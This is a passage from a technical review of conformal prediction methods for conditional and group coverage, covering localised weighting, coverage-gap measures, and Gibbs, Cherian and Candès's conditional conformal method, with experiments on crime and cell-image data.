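The shortfall comes from inputs near the edge of B, whose neighbourhoods also contain cases from outside it. Suppose B is a ball of radius r, the inputs are spread evenly, and a box kernel has bandwidth h = r/100. At a 90% target, the guarantee inside the ball is 88% with one feature but 72% with ten, because most of a ten-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. Angelopoulos and colleagues contrast this simple bound with Guan's method, which requires strong technical conditions for approximate coverage near an input.

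Hore and Barber tested both methods on simulated data with up to 50 features and 2,000 calibration cases. They chose the bandwidths so that each method relied on the equivalent of 50 calibration cases, and measured coverage separately for inputs inside and outside a ball that contained half of the population. Except when there were very few features, coverage was about one percentage point from the 90% target with the random centre and about three points from it with Guan's correction. On abalone data, coverage with the random centre was similar for males, females and infants, while coverage with Guan's correction was sometimes very uneven.

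However, two users with the same data get different intervals. In the worst simulated case, the width varied by 20–25% relative to the average. Averaging the p-values from many draws reduces this variation but lowers the guaranteed coverage to 1 − 2α, and in practice the averaged version's coverage was far too high.

Hore and Barber also bound coverage for a given calibration set, but the bound is loose. With a box kernel and m calibration cases in a typical neighbourhood, the error rate is at most α + 2/(δm)^(1/3) with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.1 and m = 1,000, the second term adds about 43 percentage points to α.

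### Too few neighbours

With n calibration cases and d features, the number of cases in a neighbourhood of bandwidth h grows only in proportion to nhᵈ. Suppose 2,000 calibration cases have features spread evenly and independently, and a neighbourhood spans a fifth of each feature's range. With one feature, the neighbourhood contains about 400 cases. With three it contains about 16, and with five fewer than one, while a finite 90% threshold needs at least nine. With ten features, the neighbourhood would have to span 74% of each range to keep 100 cases, so it would hardly be local.

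Guan therefore measures closeness mainly along directions in which the errors seem to change in size. This can reduce the number of features that matter, but the user has to learn those directions from the training data.

### What holds exactly and what holds only in the limit

Because the impossibility theorem rules out an assumption-free guarantee at every input, CQR and the localised methods combine an exact marginal guarantee with input-conditional coverage that improves as the data grow, provided that the distribution is smooth enough. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, put these methods into one framework and divide the coverage error at a given input into three parts:

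- the error in learning the score,
- the error from calibrating on a finite number of cases,
- the difference between the threshold that this input needs and the one that the method would use with unlimited calibration data.

If the score is the absolute error and every input has the same threshold, the last part never disappears when the noise varies with the input. CQR removes it if the estimated quantile curves converge to the true ones, because the ideal threshold is then zero at every input. Local weighting reduces it by shrinking the neighbourhood. The rates below omit constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem behind them assumes independent draws, bounded scores and score distributions without jumps, among other conditions.

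| Method | Marginal coverage at any sample size | Error at a given input |
|---|---|---|
| CQR | at least 1 − α | error of the quantile models + 1/√n |
| Localised, with Guan's correction | at least 1 − α | 1/√(nhᵈ) + h |
| Localised, random centre | at least 1 − α, averaged over the draw | 1/√(nhᵈ) + h |

For the localised methods, a smaller h makes the neighbourhood more relevant but leaves fewer cases in it. The best compromise is h = n^(−1/(d + 2)), which gives an error of the same order as h. The amount of data needed therefore grows with the number of features as steeply as for the neighbourhood method in the previous section.

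The calibration part of CQR's error does not depend on the number of features, and quadrupling the number of cases halves it. But the quantile models must still learn from those features, so the difficulty of handling many features remains. If the true quantiles are curved and the user fits straight lines, some error remains however much data there is.

Simulations by Min and colleagues illustrate this, using ten features, 500 calibration cases and three kinds of noise. They calculated the true coverage at 500 fixed inputs, averaged over 50 repetitions. Their quantile methods, which are close relatives of CQR, estimate the 90th percentile of the absolute error at each input and subtract it from the observed absolute error. The table gives the average distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points.

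| Method | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Noise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, one threshold | 10.4 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Localised, Guan | 10.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Quantiles from linear regression | 10.3 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| Quantiles from random forests | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Quantiles from boosted trees | 9.7 | 3.9 | 1.4 |

Flexible quantile models roughly halved the error for two kinds of noise, while linear ones did not reduce it. Local weighting helped only slightly, as expected from the rates for ten features. For the first kind of noise, no method was much better than a single threshold.

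Adapting to the input also doesn't ensure coverage when new inputs have a different distribution. When Min and colleagues drew test inputs that were 20% more spread out, marginal coverage for the second kind of noise fell to 83% for Guan's method and 86.5% for random forests. Weighting the scores by the known change in the input distribution brought both back to about 90%.

### Measuring uneven coverage

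With real data, each input usually occurs once, and its outcome is either inside the region or outside, so coverage at that input has to be inferred from other cases. A common measure, the coverage gap, is the average distance between the target and the coverage within each cluster of test inputs. Another is the lowest coverage in any slice of the input space that contains some minimum share of the test cases.

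Braun and colleagues test whether coverage holds at every input by training a classifier h(x) to predict, from the input alone, the probability that the region contains the outcome. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can do better on new cases than always answering 90%. Any improvement over that constant answer shows that coverage depends on the input or differs from 90% overall. They call this improvement the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT.

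The version that they recommend is the average, over test cases, of

sign(h(Xᵢ) − (1 − α)) × (Zᵢ − (1 − α)),

where Zᵢ is 1 if the region contains the outcome and 0 if not. Consider again the delivery firm that wanted 80% coverage and got 90% on city trips and 40% on mountain trips. A good classifier predicts more than 80% in the city, where each hit then adds 0.2 and each miss subtracts 0.8, an average of 0.10. In the mountains it predicts less than 80%, so a miss adds 0.8 and a hit subtracts 0.2, an average of 0.40. Since four trips in five are city trips, the ERT is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16. This is exactly the average distance between coverage and the target, 16 percentage points.

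A weaker classifier gives a lower value on average, so the ERT is a conservative estimate. A clearly positive value is evidence of a problem, but a value near zero can also mean that the classifier failed to detect one. The classifier must be evaluated on cases it was not trained on, so Braun and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation.

They tested the measures by adding seven irrelevant features to the simulation described at the start of this section. They used 1,500 test cases to compare constant-width intervals with ideal ones that have exactly 90% coverage at every input.

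| Measure | Constant width | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Coverage gap between clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lowest coverage in any slice | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The true average distance from the target is about 0.093 for the constant-width intervals and zero for the ideal ones, so the ERT was close to the true value in both cases. Clustering on eight features mixed quiet and noisy inputs, so it hid the difference. The search for the worst slice reported a failure even for the ideal intervals, because some of the many slices contain too many misses by chance. In a one-feature version, where the model also had to learn a curved mean, the ERT was 0.076 for the absolute error and 0.015 for CQR. This is direct evidence that CQR evens out coverage in that version.

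On real data, the ERT value found depends on the classifier. On four large regression data sets, boosted trees reached on average 68% of the highest value found by any classifier, compared with 38% for clustering and 72% for recent neural networks pretrained for tabular data. Braun and colleagues recommend boosted trees because they are almost as good as the neural networks, which needed a graphics processor, and take less than three seconds per 1,000 cases.

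In their benchmark of methods for predicting several outcomes at once, results averaged over six data sets showed a trade-off between even coverage and small regions. C-PCP had the most even coverage but also some of the largest regions. MVCS, which is designed to minimise volume, had smaller regions and less even coverage.

The ranking can also depend on how the measure weights errors. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, Braun and colleagues compared a score based on the probability of the category itself with one that adds up the probabilities of all categories at least as likely. The plain probability did better on the recommended ERT (0.007 against 0.041), but the cumulative score did better on a version based on logarithmic loss (0.191 against 0.409). They attribute the reversal to the plain score's larger number of empty regions, which are always wrong and which the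 logarithmic version penalises heavily.

The classifier can also be useful after the test. For a new input x, h(x) estimates the region's coverage at x, so a user could report the interval with a coverage of "about 70%" instead of the nominal 90%. The interval stays the same, and the reported coverage is only as reliable as the classifier.

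## Conditional conformal prediction: coverage over chosen groups and weightings of the inputs

A user who can name the important groups of inputs in advance can get a coverage guarantee for each one. If the groups don't overlap, the user divides the calibration set by group and runs split conformal prediction separately on each part. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction, after Piet Mondrian's paintings of separate coloured rectangles. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, trace it to a 2003 paper by Vovk and colleagues.

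Cases within one group are exchangeable, so the usual rank proof applies and coverage is at least 1 − α in every group. The groups can also depend on the outcome, as when Vovk calibrated spam and ordinary email separately. The user then compares each candidate outcome's score with the threshold for the group the case would belong to if that outcome were true.

### Groups that overlap

A delivery can go over a mountain road at rush hour. Calibrating each group separately gives one threshold for mountain trips and another for rush-hour trips, and it is unclear which one this delivery should get.

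The user could divide the cases into cells that don't overlap, such as "mountain road at rush hour", but the number of cells grows quickly as features are added. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, used simulated data with ten yes-or-no features, and each answer to each feature defined a group. With 15,000 calibration cases, each of the 20 groups had about 7,500. But the answers combine into 1,024 cells with about 15 cases each, and the 90% threshold for a cell with 15 scores would be the largest score.

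Barber and colleagues' remedy is to use the largest threshold among the groups that contain the new input. This gives every group at least the coverage it needs, and often more. Suppose the firm wants 80% coverage for all trips, for mountain trips and for rush-hour trips. Assume the four kinds of trip in the table are equally common, prediction errors are normal with mean zero, and the calibration set is very large. The separate thresholds are then 2.57 minutes for all trips and 3.18 for each of the other two groups. The last two columns show an alternative that starts with a margin of 1.28 minutes and adds another 1.28 each for a mountain road and for rush hour.

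| Kind of trip | Standard deviation (minutes) | Largest threshold | Coverage | Added margins | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, off-peak | 1 | 2.57 | 99.0% | 1.28 | 80% |
| Mountain, off-peak | 2 | 3.18 | 88.8% | 2.56 | 80% |
| City, rush hour | 2 | 3.18 | 88.8% | 2.56 | 80% |
| Mountain, rush hour | 3 | 3.18 | 71.1% | 3.84 | 80% |

With the largest threshold, coverage is 80% for mountain trips and rush-hour trips but 87% over all trips, and the average interval is 18% longer than with added margins. Conditional conformal prediction finds such margins from a finite calibration set and keeps a coverage guarantee.

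### Coverage as an average of weighted errors

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, begin by rewriting coverage at every input. A region has coverage 1 − α at almost every input exactly when

𝔼[ f(Xₙ₊₁) · (1{Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the region contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. If coverage is correct at each input, the term in round brackets averages zero there, so multiplying it by a weight f(x) changes nothing. For the converse, Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, chooses f to be 1 where coverage is too high and −1 where it is too low. The left side is then the average distance between coverage and the target, which is zero only if coverage is correct almost everywhere.

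The firm in the earlier example wanted 80% coverage and got 90% on city trips, which made up four trips in five, and 40% on mountain trips. With f equal to 1 everywhere, the weighted error is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0, so marginal coverage is correct. With f equal to 1 for mountain trips and 0 for city trips, the error is −0.2 × 0.40 = −0.08, so coverage on mountain trips is too low.

No useful method can satisfy the condition for every f when inputs vary continuously, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a chosen class F. The user picks d functions of the input, Φ₁ to Φ_d, and F consists of all sums

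f(x) = β₁Φ₁(x) + … + β_dΦ_d(x).

If the only function is the constant 1, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. If each function Φ is the indicator of a group (1 for inputs in the group, 0 for others), the condition gives coverage within each group, even if the groups overlap.

The functions can also be quantities such as distance. A non-negative weighting f describes a population in which an input x comes up in proportion to f(x). If f is a trip's distance, a 40 km trip counts four times as much as a 10 km trip, and 80% coverage means that the intervals are right for trips that make up 80% of the kilometres driven. If F contains the constant and the distance, and no trip is longer than 50 km, F also contains 50 minus the distance, which gives short trips more weight. Tibshirani and colleagues' weighted method corrects for one known change in the inputs, whereas conditional conformal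 prediction covers every change that a non-negative function in F describes, and the user doesn't have to know which one will occur.

### Split conformal prediction as a regression with only a constant

The method uses quantile regression to find the thresholds. For a threshold θ and a score S, the pinball loss is

ℓ(θ, S) = (1 − α)(S − θ) if S ≥ θ, and α(θ − S) if S < θ.

This is the penalty that conformalised quantile regression (CQR) uses to fit its quantile curves. Here the user applies it to the calibration scores.

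The firm's nine errors (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3 and 4.0 minutes) and a trial score S for the new trip make ten scores. With α = 0.2, raising θ by a small amount δ reduces the total loss by 0.8δ for each score above θ and increases it by 0.2δ for each score below. The two effects balance when eight scores are below θ and two are above, so every θ from the eighth smallest score to the ninth minimises the total loss.

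If the user takes the smallest of these values, the trial score passes when it is at or below the eighth smallest of the ten scores. That happens exactly when S is at most 2.3 minutes, so the region is the ordinary split conformal one. (Gibbs and colleagues recommend the largest minimiser for this equivalence, but in this example it would give a margin of 4.0 minutes.)

### From a constant to a function

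Conditional conformal prediction replaces the single number θ with a function of the input. For a trial score S, let ĝ_S be the function g in F that minimises

ℓ(g(X₁), S₁) + … + ℓ(g(Xₙ), Sₙ) + ℓ(g(Xₙ₊₁), S).

An outcome y belongs to the region if its score is no larger than the fitted threshold at the new input:

C(Xₙ₊₁) = { y : S ≤ ĝ_S(Xₙ₊₁), where S = s(Xₙ₊₁, y) }.

F is therefore both the set of weightings for which the guarantee holds and the set of functions that can serve as thresholds.

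The original model and the score stay fixed because the user trained them on separate data. Only the threshold function changes with the trial score, so the method applies full conformal prediction to the calibration step alone. Min and colleagues group it with the localised methods because those also keep the score and adapt the threshold.

Conditional conformal prediction works with any score, including the one from CQR. CQR usually corrects the interval by the same amount for every trip, but if F contains the constant and an indicator for mountain roads, conditional conformal prediction can correct it by different amounts for mountain trips and other trips. A two-sided version fits separate functions for the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the signed error, so the interval can extend further on one side of the prediction than on the other.

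### Why the coverage holds

The proof uses the regression in which the trial score is the new case's true score, Sₙ₊₁. The user doesn't know this score, but the true outcome is in the region exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ ĝ(Xₙ₊₁), where ĝ is this regression's fitted function.

1. Take any f in F and add a small multiple ε of it to the fitted function ĝ. The result is still in F, so it can't have a lower total loss than ĝ.
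2. For a case with a score above ĝ, the loss changes at the rate −(1 − α)f(Xᵢ) as ε grows from zero. For a case with a score below ĝ, it changes at the rate αf(Xᵢ). If no score lies exactly on ĝ, these rates must add up to zero. Rearranging gives

   Σ f(Xᵢ) · (1{Sᵢ ≤ ĝ(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0,

   where the sum runs over all n + 1 cases.
3. The regression treats the new case like the old ones, so by exchangeability all n + 1 terms have the same expected value. Their sum is zero, so each expected value is zero, including that of the new case. This is the required condition.

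In practice some scores do lie exactly on the fitted function, because the pinball loss has a kink there. The region counts these cases as covered. For a non-negative f, this can raise the sum above zero but cannot lower it, so weighted coverage is at least 1 − α. How much the sum can rise depends on the number of such cases. If the scores vary continuously, a fitted function with d adjustable coefficients passes through at most d of the n + 1 scores with probability one.

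### The guarantee for groups

If the data are independent draws from one distribution, Gibbs and colleagues' theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α under every non-negative weighting in F with a positive average. This holds for any sample size and any distribution, even if some scores are tied. If F contains the constants, marginal coverage is also at least 1 − α.

When F consists of group indicators and the scores vary continuously, coverage within each listed group G satisfies

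1 − α ≤ P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + |𝒢| / ((n + 1)P(G)),

where |𝒢| is the number of listed groups and P(G) is the probability that an input belongs to G. With five groups, 999 calibration cases, a 90% target and a group that contains a fifth of the population, the excess is at most 5/(1,000 × 0.2) = 0.025, so coverage is between 90% and 92.5%. For a group that contains only 5% of the population, the upper bound is 100%, which says nothing. If the only group is the whole population, the formula gives the usual upper bound of split conformal prediction.

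The upper bound allows for all five scores on the fitted function belonging to the same group. If the groups don't overlap, at most one score in each group can lie on the fitted function, so the excess in the example is at most half a percentage point.

Coverage at a single input isn't guaranteed, because a weighting that picks out one input usually isn't in F. It can still be correct if the threshold that each input needs is given by a function in F, as in the table of added margins. The fitted function then approaches that function as the calibration set grows. Without an assumption about the data, though, the user can't be sure that F contains it.

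Groups outside F have no coverage guarantee either, even if they are the overlap of two listed groups. Suppose mountain trips at rush hour have a standard deviation of 6 minutes instead of 3, with everything else in the earlier table unchanged. Margins built by adding a term for each group can no longer fit all four kinds of trip. In large samples, the margins are about 1.0 minute for city trips off-peak, 3.5 for city trips at rush hour and mountain trips off-peak, and 6.0 for mountain trips at rush hour. Coverage is 68% in the first and last rows of the table and 92% in the two middle ones, although all trips, mountain trips and rush-hour trips still average 80%. To protect mountain trips at rush hour, the firm must add their indicator to F, which here would bring all four kinds of trip to 80%.

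The probability also averages over calibration sets. With a 90% target and five separate groups of 200 calibration cases each, coverage in one group varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with less than one point for overall coverage with a single calibration set of 1,000 cases. Listing more groups therefore adds guarantees that hold on average, but makes each group's coverage less certain for the data in hand.

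The theorem assumes that the user chooses F without looking at the calibration scores. The user can learn the functions in F from the training set. But the theorem no longer applies if the user finds a group with poor coverage in the calibration set, adds it to F and calibrates again on the same data. Gibbs and colleagues still expect small adjustments of this kind to do little harm.

### Computing the region

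Taken literally, the definition requires a new regression for every trial score. Gibbs and colleagues avoid this by giving each case a multiplier η. It equals −α if the case's score is below the fitted function and 1 − α if it is above. For a score exactly on the function, η can take any value from −α to 1 − α. The multipliers solve the dual problem, a second optimisation problem with the same solution:

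maximise η₁S₁ + … + ηₙSₙ + ηₙ₊₁S,

subject to −α ≤ ηᵢ ≤ 1 − α for every case, and Σ ηᵢf(Xᵢ) = 0 for every f in F.

The new case passes if its multiplier is below 1 − α. This version of the region leaves out some trial scores that lie exactly on the fitted function but keeps the coverage guarantee. It also settles which minimiser to use. With the firm's nine errors and 80% confidence, the eight smallest of the ten scores get multipliers of −0.2 and the two largest get 0.8. The new trip's multiplier is therefore −0.2 if its score is below 2.3 minutes and 0.8 if it is above.

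The new case's multiplier never falls as its trial score rises. To see this, compare the best multipliers for trial scores of 3 and 5. Each set does at least as well as the other in its own problem. Adding these two inequalities gives

(5 − 3) × (multiplier at 5 − multiplier at 3) ≥ 0.

A trial score therefore passes exactly when it is no larger than some cutoff. If the score is the absolute error, the region is a single interval, the prediction plus or minus the cutoff.

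The user can find the cutoff by repeatedly halving a range of trial scores. A faster method works when there is no penalty on the functions in F. The user first fits the quantile regression to the n calibration cases alone and sets the trial score to the fitted value at the new input. The new case then lies exactly on the function and can have a multiplier of zero. From there, standard linear programming steps alternately raise the multiplier and the trial score until the multiplier reaches 1 − α. The user fits the first regression only once, and each new input needs only these updates.

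If no score can exceed a known value M, the user can also fit the regression once per new input, with M as the trial score, and accept every outcome whose score is at most the fitted threshold. The resulting region contains the exact region, so its coverage is at least as high.

### Exact coverage through a random cutoff

The excess coverage comes from the cases on the fitted function. To remove it, the user draws a random number U, uniform between −α and 1 − α, and accepts an outcome only if its multiplier is below U.

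With the firm's nine errors and 75% confidence, ordinary split conformal prediction rounds the rank 7.5 up to 8 and gives 80% coverage. In the dual problem, the seven smallest of the ten scores have multipliers of −0.25 and the two largest have 0.75. The multipliers must add up to zero, so the eighth smallest score has a multiplier of 0.25. A new trip whose score ranks eighth passes if U is above 0.25, which has probability one half. Coverage is therefore 7/10 + ½ × 1/10 = 75%.

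The same calculation works for every f in F. A case with multiplier η passes with probability 1 − α − η, which differs from the target by −η. These differences cancel when weighted by f, because Σ ηᵢf(Xᵢ) = 0. Coverage is therefore exactly 1 − α in every listed group, for any distribution and with no assumption about ties.

The random region is never larger than the ordinary one, because U can't exceed 1 − α. But two users with the same data can get different intervals, and the extra draw gives no information about the new case. Randomizing mainly helps when F has many functions relative to the number of calibration cases, because the excess coverage can then be large.

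### Too many functions, and what a penalty does

If F has n + 1 or more independent functions, the regression can usually fit all n calibration scores and the trial score exactly. Any trial score, however large, then lies on the fitted function. The basic method accepts such scores, so the region is the whole real line. Full conformal prediction with least squares fails in the same way when there are more features than cases.

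The region can be infinite for some inputs even when F is small. If the new input belongs to a listed group, the multipliers in that group must add up to zero. The region is finite only if the new case's multiplier can reach 1 − α. The group's calibration cases must then offset it, and each can offset at most α. A finite region therefore requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases in every listed group that contains the input.

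To use a rich class, the user minimises the average loss over the n + 1 cases plus a penalty that discourages complicated threshold functions. Gibbs and colleagues mainly consider

g(x) = g_K(x) + β₁Φ₁(x) + … + β_dΦ_d(x),

where g_K is a flexible function built from a kernel K that measures the similarity of two inputs. The penalty is λ times the squared size of g_K, where size is a measure of how complicated the function is. It applies to g_K alone, so coverage is still at least 1 − α under every non-negative combination of Φ₁ to Φ_d. A user can thus put the most important groups in the unpenalised part and let the kernel part adapt to everything else.

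For weightings that involve the kernel part, the penalty causes a coverage error, but the user can estimate it. Consider a weighting K(x, ·) that emphasises inputs near x. Apart from a small excess due to scores on the fitted function, coverage under this weighting is about

1 − α − 2λĝ_K(x) / (average of K(x, Xᵢ)),

where ĝ_K is the kernel part of a regression on the calibration cases. If λ = 0.01, ĝ_K(x) = 1.5 minutes and the average weight is 0.3, coverage near x is about 10 percentage points below the target. Coverage is too low where the kernel part raises the threshold, because the penalty prevents it from raising the threshold far enough. Where the kernel part lowers the threshold, coverage is too high for the same reason.

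The error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to √(d log n/n) under conditions on the distribution. The result holds for all weightings in the class at once, provided they don't concentrate on too small a share of the population. The estimate is of coverage over a neighbourhood of x, whose size depends on the kernel, rather than at x itself. The theory also requires λ to be fixed in advance, but Gibbs and colleagues chose it by cross-validation in their experiments and saw no clear loss of coverage.

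They also consider penalizing the steepest slope of the flexible part. The coverage error under a weighting f is then at most λ times the steepest slope of f, divided by the average of f, again apart from the effect of scores that lie on the fitted function. Marginal coverage stays at or above the target because a constant weighting has no slope. The guarantee is weakest for weightings that single out small regions. They prefer kernels because their bound on the excess coverage under this penalty shrinks very slowly when there are many features.

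### Plain quantile regression

A simpler method leaves out the trial score, fits the threshold function to the calibration scores once, and applies it to all new inputs. Jung and colleagues proposed this for overlapping groups. Their threshold starts from any initial function and adds a number for each group that contains the input. The regression fits these numbers.

With unlimited data and continuous scores, coverage is exactly 1 − α in every listed group, because the regression minimizes the average pinball loss. If coverage were wrong in one group, changing that group's number would still lower the loss. Gibbs and colleagues took this link between minimizing the loss and coverage from Jung and colleagues.

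The plain fit leaves out the trial score, so its coverage can fall below the target when data are limited. Suppose a group that overlaps with no other has ten calibration cases and the target is 80%. Any threshold from the eighth smallest score to the ninth minimises the loss, and taking the eighth gives average coverage of 8/11, or 73%. Conditional conformal prediction uses the ninth, which gives 9/11, or 82%. The shortfall tends to grow with the number of functions per calibration case. In Gibbs and colleagues' simulations, it was already noticeable at one function for every 20 cases.

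On the other hand, plain quantile regression has a guarantee for the calibration set in hand. According to Gibbs and colleagues, Jung and colleagues' bound on the coverage error in a group G is of the order of

( (log(1/δ) + d log n) / (nP(G)²) )^(1/4)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the number of groups. Halving this error takes about 16 times as much data. The bound also requires that the scores not be too concentrated around any value.

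Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves a better bound for the same regression without assumptions about the distribution of the scores. For nearly all calibration sets, the error rate in every listed group exceeds α by at most a constant times

√(αr/P(G)) + r/P(G), where r = (d log n + t)/n,

and t is larger the more certain the user wants to be. In large samples, halving the excess takes about four times as much data. Apart from the logarithm, no method that sets thresholds from the calibration data can improve on this rate for every distribution.

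The theorem doesn't give the value of the constant. If it were 1, the excess would be about 36 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases and about 2 points with 100,000. These figures assume five groups, a 90% target, 99% assurance and a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Duchi also gives a bound with explicit constants for groups that don't overlap, but with 100,000 cases it still allows coverage to fall short by about 58 points. These bounds show how the error shrinks with more cases, but they are too loose for a user with a few thousand cases to predict coverage from them.

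The excess coverage in conditional conformal prediction is at most proportional to d/n, so doubling the data halves this bound. The bound concerns the average over calibration sets, while the bounds for plain regression hold for nearly every single set, so comparing them is not fair. Bian and Barber rule out only a single-set guarantee for full conformal methods that holds for every algorithm. Duchi cites them when stating that full conformal methods can't have single-set guarantees, which is too broad. When F contains only the constants, conditional conformal prediction is the split method, which does have a single-set guarantee. For larger classes, Gibbs and colleagues prove no such guarantee, but in their simulations coverage varied little between calibration sets.

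### Coverage for cases with the same threshold

Even when coverage is correct in every group, it can differ between cases with long intervals and cases with short ones. For example, a method that returned every possible outcome for a random 80% of inputs and no outcomes for the rest would have 80% coverage in every group.

Jung and colleagues' second algorithm therefore requires correct coverage among the cases that share both a group and a threshold. It restricts thresholds to a grid and finds the combination of group and threshold with the largest coverage error, weighted by how often that combination occurs. It then shifts the threshold for those cases and repeats these steps until all remaining errors are small. The process must end because each large correction lowers the pinball loss.

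If the remaining calibration error is ε, coverage for a combination with probability p is within √(ε/p) of the target, so the guarantee is weaker for rarer combinations. With ε = 0.0004, coverage is within 10 percentage points of the target for a combination that contains 4% of cases and within 20 points for one that contains 1%.

Guaranteeing these results in advance requires an unrealistically large sample. Even for the most evenly spread scores, with 20 groups and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 10¹⁹ calibration cases. Another theorem in the paper gives a much better bound using the number of corrections the algorithm actually made, which averaged 46 in the paper's simulation.

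### Groups that depend on the outcome or that nobody recorded

In all the regression methods so far, the groups depend only on the input. Bairaktari and colleagues let the functions depend on the outcome as well, so a group can be "trips that take more than an hour" or "toxic comments that mention a religion". They named their method after Wassily Kandinsky, who painted overlapping circles, because its groups can overlap. When they don't, the method is the same as Mondrian prediction except for the small-sample correction.

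The user fits one quantile regression to the calibration scores, using functions Φ(x, y) of both input and outcome. For a new input, the fitted threshold q̂(x, y) can differ between candidate outcomes, and the region contains every y whose score is at most q̂(x, y). If long trips form a group, for example, the firm compares a candidate duration of 70 minutes with the threshold for long trips and one of 50 minutes with the threshold for the others. With a score that has no ties, coverage in a group G is within

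(1/P(G)) · [ C√(d/n) + d/n + max(α, 1 − α)√(2 ln(4/δ)/n) ]

of the target for all groups at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the number of groups and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If scores can tie, the user first adds a little random noise to them.

This bound shrinks at the same rate as Duchi's, except that it lacks the factor log n. Unlike Duchi's, its leading term does not become smaller when α is small. In the example with five groups and 100,000 cases, the last two terms alone come to about 3.9 percentage points at 90% assurance.

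Membership in a group can also be a matter of probability. Suppose the firm wants 80% coverage for trips in snow but its records don't mention the weather. If the date, route and duration imply a 30% chance that a trip was in snow, it counts as 0.3 of a snow trip in the regression. The input and outcome alone determine whether the region covers a trip, so replacing the yes-or-no answer about snow with its probability leaves the average weighted error the same. The guarantee assumes that the probabilities are correct, but in practice the user has to estimate them, and errors in the estimates can cause errors in coverage.

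Bairaktari and colleagues also extend conditional conformal prediction to functions of the outcome. For each candidate outcome y, the user adds the new case with that outcome to the regression and checks whether its score is at most the fitted threshold. The average coverage error in a group is at most d/((n + 1)P(G)), the same amount as in Gibbs and colleagues' upper bound. However, the argument that reduces the search to a single cutoff no longer applies directly, because changing y changes the functions Φ as well as the score. A direct calculation therefore needs one regression for every candidate outcome of every new input, while the plain version needs one regression in total.

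## Conditional conformal prediction on crime data, cell images and language-model answers

Gibbs and colleagues tested conditional conformal prediction on the records of 1,994 US communities that Barber and colleagues used for the jackknife+. They predicted each community's violent crime rate from nine features: its population, unemployment rate and median income, the percentages of residents who are Black, White, Hispanic and Asian, and the percentages aged 12 to 21 and 65 or over.

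### Crime rates and racial make-up

The crime-data experiment was designed for a user whose main worry is that coverage depends on a community's racial make-up, so the unpenalised part of F contained the constant and the four racial percentages. A penalised kernel part let the threshold adapt to the other features, with the penalty chosen by cross-validation on the calibration set. Each run used 650 communities to fit a linear regression, 650 to calibrate and 694 to test, with absolute errors as scores and a coverage target of 90%. The results are averages over 200 random splits.

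Split conformal prediction had correct coverage only when all communities were weighted equally. Conditional conformal prediction reached the target with equal weights and also when communities were weighted by any of the four racial percentages. Scores on the fitted function pushed its coverage only about half a percentage point above the target.

Gibbs and colleagues also checked groups that the guarantee doesn't cover: the top half, the top 30% and the top 10% of communities for each racial percentage. Their method's coverage of these groups was better than split conformal prediction's in every setting. A threshold that rises or falls with a percentage also changes for communities at the top of the range, but it would fit them badly if the errors changed abruptly there.

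They also used the kernel part to estimate coverage in the neighbourhood of each training and calibration community. The estimates were below 90% for communities with many older residents and above 90% for those with high median incomes. At two chosen points, the estimates were close to the actual coverage on the test communities. These neighbourhoods were broad, since each weighted average was about as precise as a plain average over 275 of the 694 test communities.

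### Against conformalised quantile regression and localised prediction

Gibbs and colleagues also used the crime data to compare conditional conformal prediction with ordinary split calibration. They took scores from least squares and from two versions of conformalised quantile regression (CQR), one using linear quantile regression and one using quantile random forests. F contained the constant and all nine features, and they applied no penalty. For each combination of score and calibration method, they recorded the highest and lowest error rates across the weightings by single features.

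With ordinary calibration, marginal coverage was correct, but the error rates under some weightings differed from 10% even for the two CQR scores, though the differences were fairly small for linear quantile regression. Conditional conformal prediction had a 10% error rate under every weighting when it used the random cutoff, and slightly too high coverage when it didn't. All the intervals had similar lengths except those from least squares with ordinary calibration, which were wider. Conditional calibration thus shortened the intervals when the score didn't adapt to the input, and added little length when it did. The test used only weightings in F, for which the theorem guarantees coverage, so it doesn't show which method is better for other groups.

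With the same kernel, conditional conformal prediction and Guan's localised method both had correct marginal coverage and missed the target coverage by similar amounts in the two neighbourhoods from the first experiment. Conditional conformal prediction also provides an estimate of this error from the calibration data, which Guan's method does not. A user of Guan's method could still measure the error on new labelled cases, for example with the classifier test of Braun and colleagues, so the built-in estimate is most useful when labelled cases are scarce.

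### Cell images from unrecorded experiments

RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells that received one of 1,339 genetic treatments, and the task is to identify the treatment. The images come from 51 experiments on four cell types. Small differences in how laboratories run an experiment change how the images look, so coverage can vary between experiments. If a new image has no record of its experiment, the user can't group it by experiment.

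Gibbs and colleagues replaced the missing record with a prediction. They took a neural network already trained on 37 of the experiments and divided the images from the other 14 equally into training and test images. They used half of the training images to fit a regression that estimates, from the network's internal features, the probability that an image belongs to each of the 14 experiments. They used these probabilities as the functions in F and the other half of the training images for calibration. Since the probabilities sum to 1 for every image, F contains the constant function, and the marginal guarantee holds too.

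At a 90% target, the coverage of split conformal prediction varied widely between experiments and cell types, while conditional conformal prediction stayed close to 90% in all of them. The results were nearly the same when F instead used 70 principal components, the directions in which the network's internal features vary most. Finding these directions doesn't require knowing which experiment any image came from.

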